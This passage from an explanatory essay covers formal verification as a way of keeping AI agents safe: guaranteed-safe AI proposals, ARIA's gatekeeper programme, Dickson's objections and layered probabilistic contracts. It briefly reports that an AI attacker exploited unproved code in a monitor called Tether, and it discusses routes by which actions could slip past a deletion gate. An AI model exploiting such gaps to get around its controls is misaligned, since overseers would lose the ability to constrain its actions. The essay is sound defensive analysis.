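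Models are also getting better at working out the rule. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Memory may explain part of this, since the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. A program's code contains many clues about its purpose, but an office may have no record of who is allowed to approve the deletion of a contract. If the office has never decided, no model can infer the rule.

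Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar view from a recent case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's software kit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the code is now correct. They argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells expertise in all three, but others agree. Keles, who is optimistic about verification, observes that verified systems can still have bugs. Metz, in the New York Times article *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

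Easier proofs could still help agents by securing the code that translates their system calls into abstract actions. That code was unproved in *Tether*, the monitor with a policy proved in Lean, and an AI attacker exploited it. Proving it correct is now more realistic, though real agents run many processes at once, which the October proofs don't cover.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

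The most ambitious proposal for using such proofs is older than they are. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
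- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI that finds the proof can be untrusted, because a much simpler program can check the result, as Rocq did for Claude's proofs.

Baheri and Wei's certificates are a small working example of the same design. The world model lists possible next states with probabilities estimated from logs, the specification is the set of unsafe states, and the verifier computes the worst case.

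R1 fits the proposal well. The world model has to include only the files, the approvals and the effect of each tool call. The specification is a single formula, and the verifier only has to check a short proof by induction. None of this requires predicting people or physics, provided that every deletion passes through the gate and each recorded approval came from someone entitled to give it.

"Cause no harm" is harder to prove than R1. Suppose the user approves the deletion of a file that turns out to be the only record of a customer's allergy. R1 holds, but someone may be hurt months later. To rule out such harm, the world model would have to represent who relies on the file, what they would do without it and whether another copy exists.

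The specification is just as hard. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives one of the more precise definitions of harm. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse for that person than some default, when an alternative would have led to a better one. If the assistant rejects a supplier's late invoice, the supplier loses money, but whether this counts as harm depends on whether the default is payment or non-payment. The definition requires a default but doesn't specify which one to use. To apply it, an office would need a causal model, a default and a ranking of outcomes for everybody its assistant might affect.

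ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, took up the proposal in its Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million and Dalrymple as programme director. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only when its actions come with a suitable guarantee. People and AI systems would write the world models and specifications together, for uses such as running electricity networks. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning organisation, because it expected general-purpose models to improve quickly enough, and shifted its effort towards tools for writing and checking models and specifications. The October proofs suggest that relying on general-purpose models was reasonable for writing proofs. Even with better tools, a gatekeeper that works on a real electricity network is still some way off.

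### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are unlikely to provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly, and no adequate description exists for biology, chemistry or human behaviour. Even if we knew the laws perfectly, we couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone, for example, would require predicting what it does in every human body.

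Dickson also doubted that AI would supply the missing models in time to matter. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because they show that machines can derive consequences from a model, but not that they can write an accurate model of a cell. Compiled code is unusually easy to model accurately, because engineers have written down the processor's rules and designed the hardware to follow them.

The objection is weak against R1, because a file system is digital too. It still applies at the model's boundaries, where a person might click "approve" without reading the request, or another program might delete files by a route that the gate doesn't monitor. These problems are serious for an office, but an engineer can investigate them one by one.

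The objection is much stronger against a specification like "cause no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues reply to part of it in the original proposal, where they say that the model of the world doesn't have to be complete. It needs enough detail for the specification and the setting, and where something is unknown it can allow for every possibility, as the worst-case braking check does for a wet road.

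This works when some useful action is safe even in the worst case. A model that allows for every possible reaction to an email includes one in which the recipient does something terrible, so the assistant could never send any. Not sending an email may also cause harm, for instance if a customer doesn't hear about a product recall. In such a model no action is provably harmless, so the verifier has to reject every option.

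The more successful reply is to prove something narrower. A cap on the day's total transfers limits the losses from them, whatever the reason they were made, though it doesn't prevent a libellous message. In the DNA example, an engineer could prove that a synthesis machine refuses any order that lacks a valid signature from a screening service, instead of proving that a sequence is harmless. That proof covers only software and cryptography. The screeners still have to judge the biology, and they can make mistakes. This accepts Dickson's point about biology but still removes one way of getting around the screening.

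### Probabilistic contracts in three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give up on certainty and divide the problem instead. Their position paper assigns each safety question to the moment when the information needed to answer it becomes available:

- The user layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes anything.
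- The operational layer checks whether the current situation is one in which the agent may act.
- The functional layer checks the action while it is under way.

In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. The user layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements as it drives.

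Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer serves as the assumption of the next. With U, O and F for the events that the three guarantees hold, the chain rule of probability gives

P(U and O and F) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O).

If only the three separate probabilities are available, there is still a lower limit:

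P(U and O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2.

If each layer's guarantee holds in 99% of runs, all three hold together in at least 97%. An office that starts 2,000 runs a day could therefore have up to 60 failures a day on average. If each guarantee holds in only 60% of runs, the calculated lower bound is below zero and therefore useless. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities properly from an agent's traces, which are not independent samples, or how to keep the estimates valid as conditions change.

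Their stronger claim is that no single layer can certify all three kinds of safety. But a gate that acts just before an action takes effect can use everything the agent has learned by then. They reply that such a gate would contain all three stages, but then the claim depends partly on how one counts layers. The practical advice to check each condition as soon as the information exists, and again when it may have changed, still holds.

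The layers add little for R1. The approval record and the proposed deletion are both available to the gate when it runs, so it can decide the case exactly, and a 99% contract would be weaker than the existing proof. A separate operational check could still help test the proof's assumptions, for example that the "archive" tool has not started erasing old versions.

The user layer must guarantee with a known probability that a plan contains no ethical violations, so the requirement to "cause no harm" reappears there. To measure that probability, someone has to label plans as harmful or harmless. Ray calculates that even a one-step check that may miss 1% of harmful plans needs at least 99 examples of harmful plans, and those examples have to resemble the harm the assistant would actually cause.
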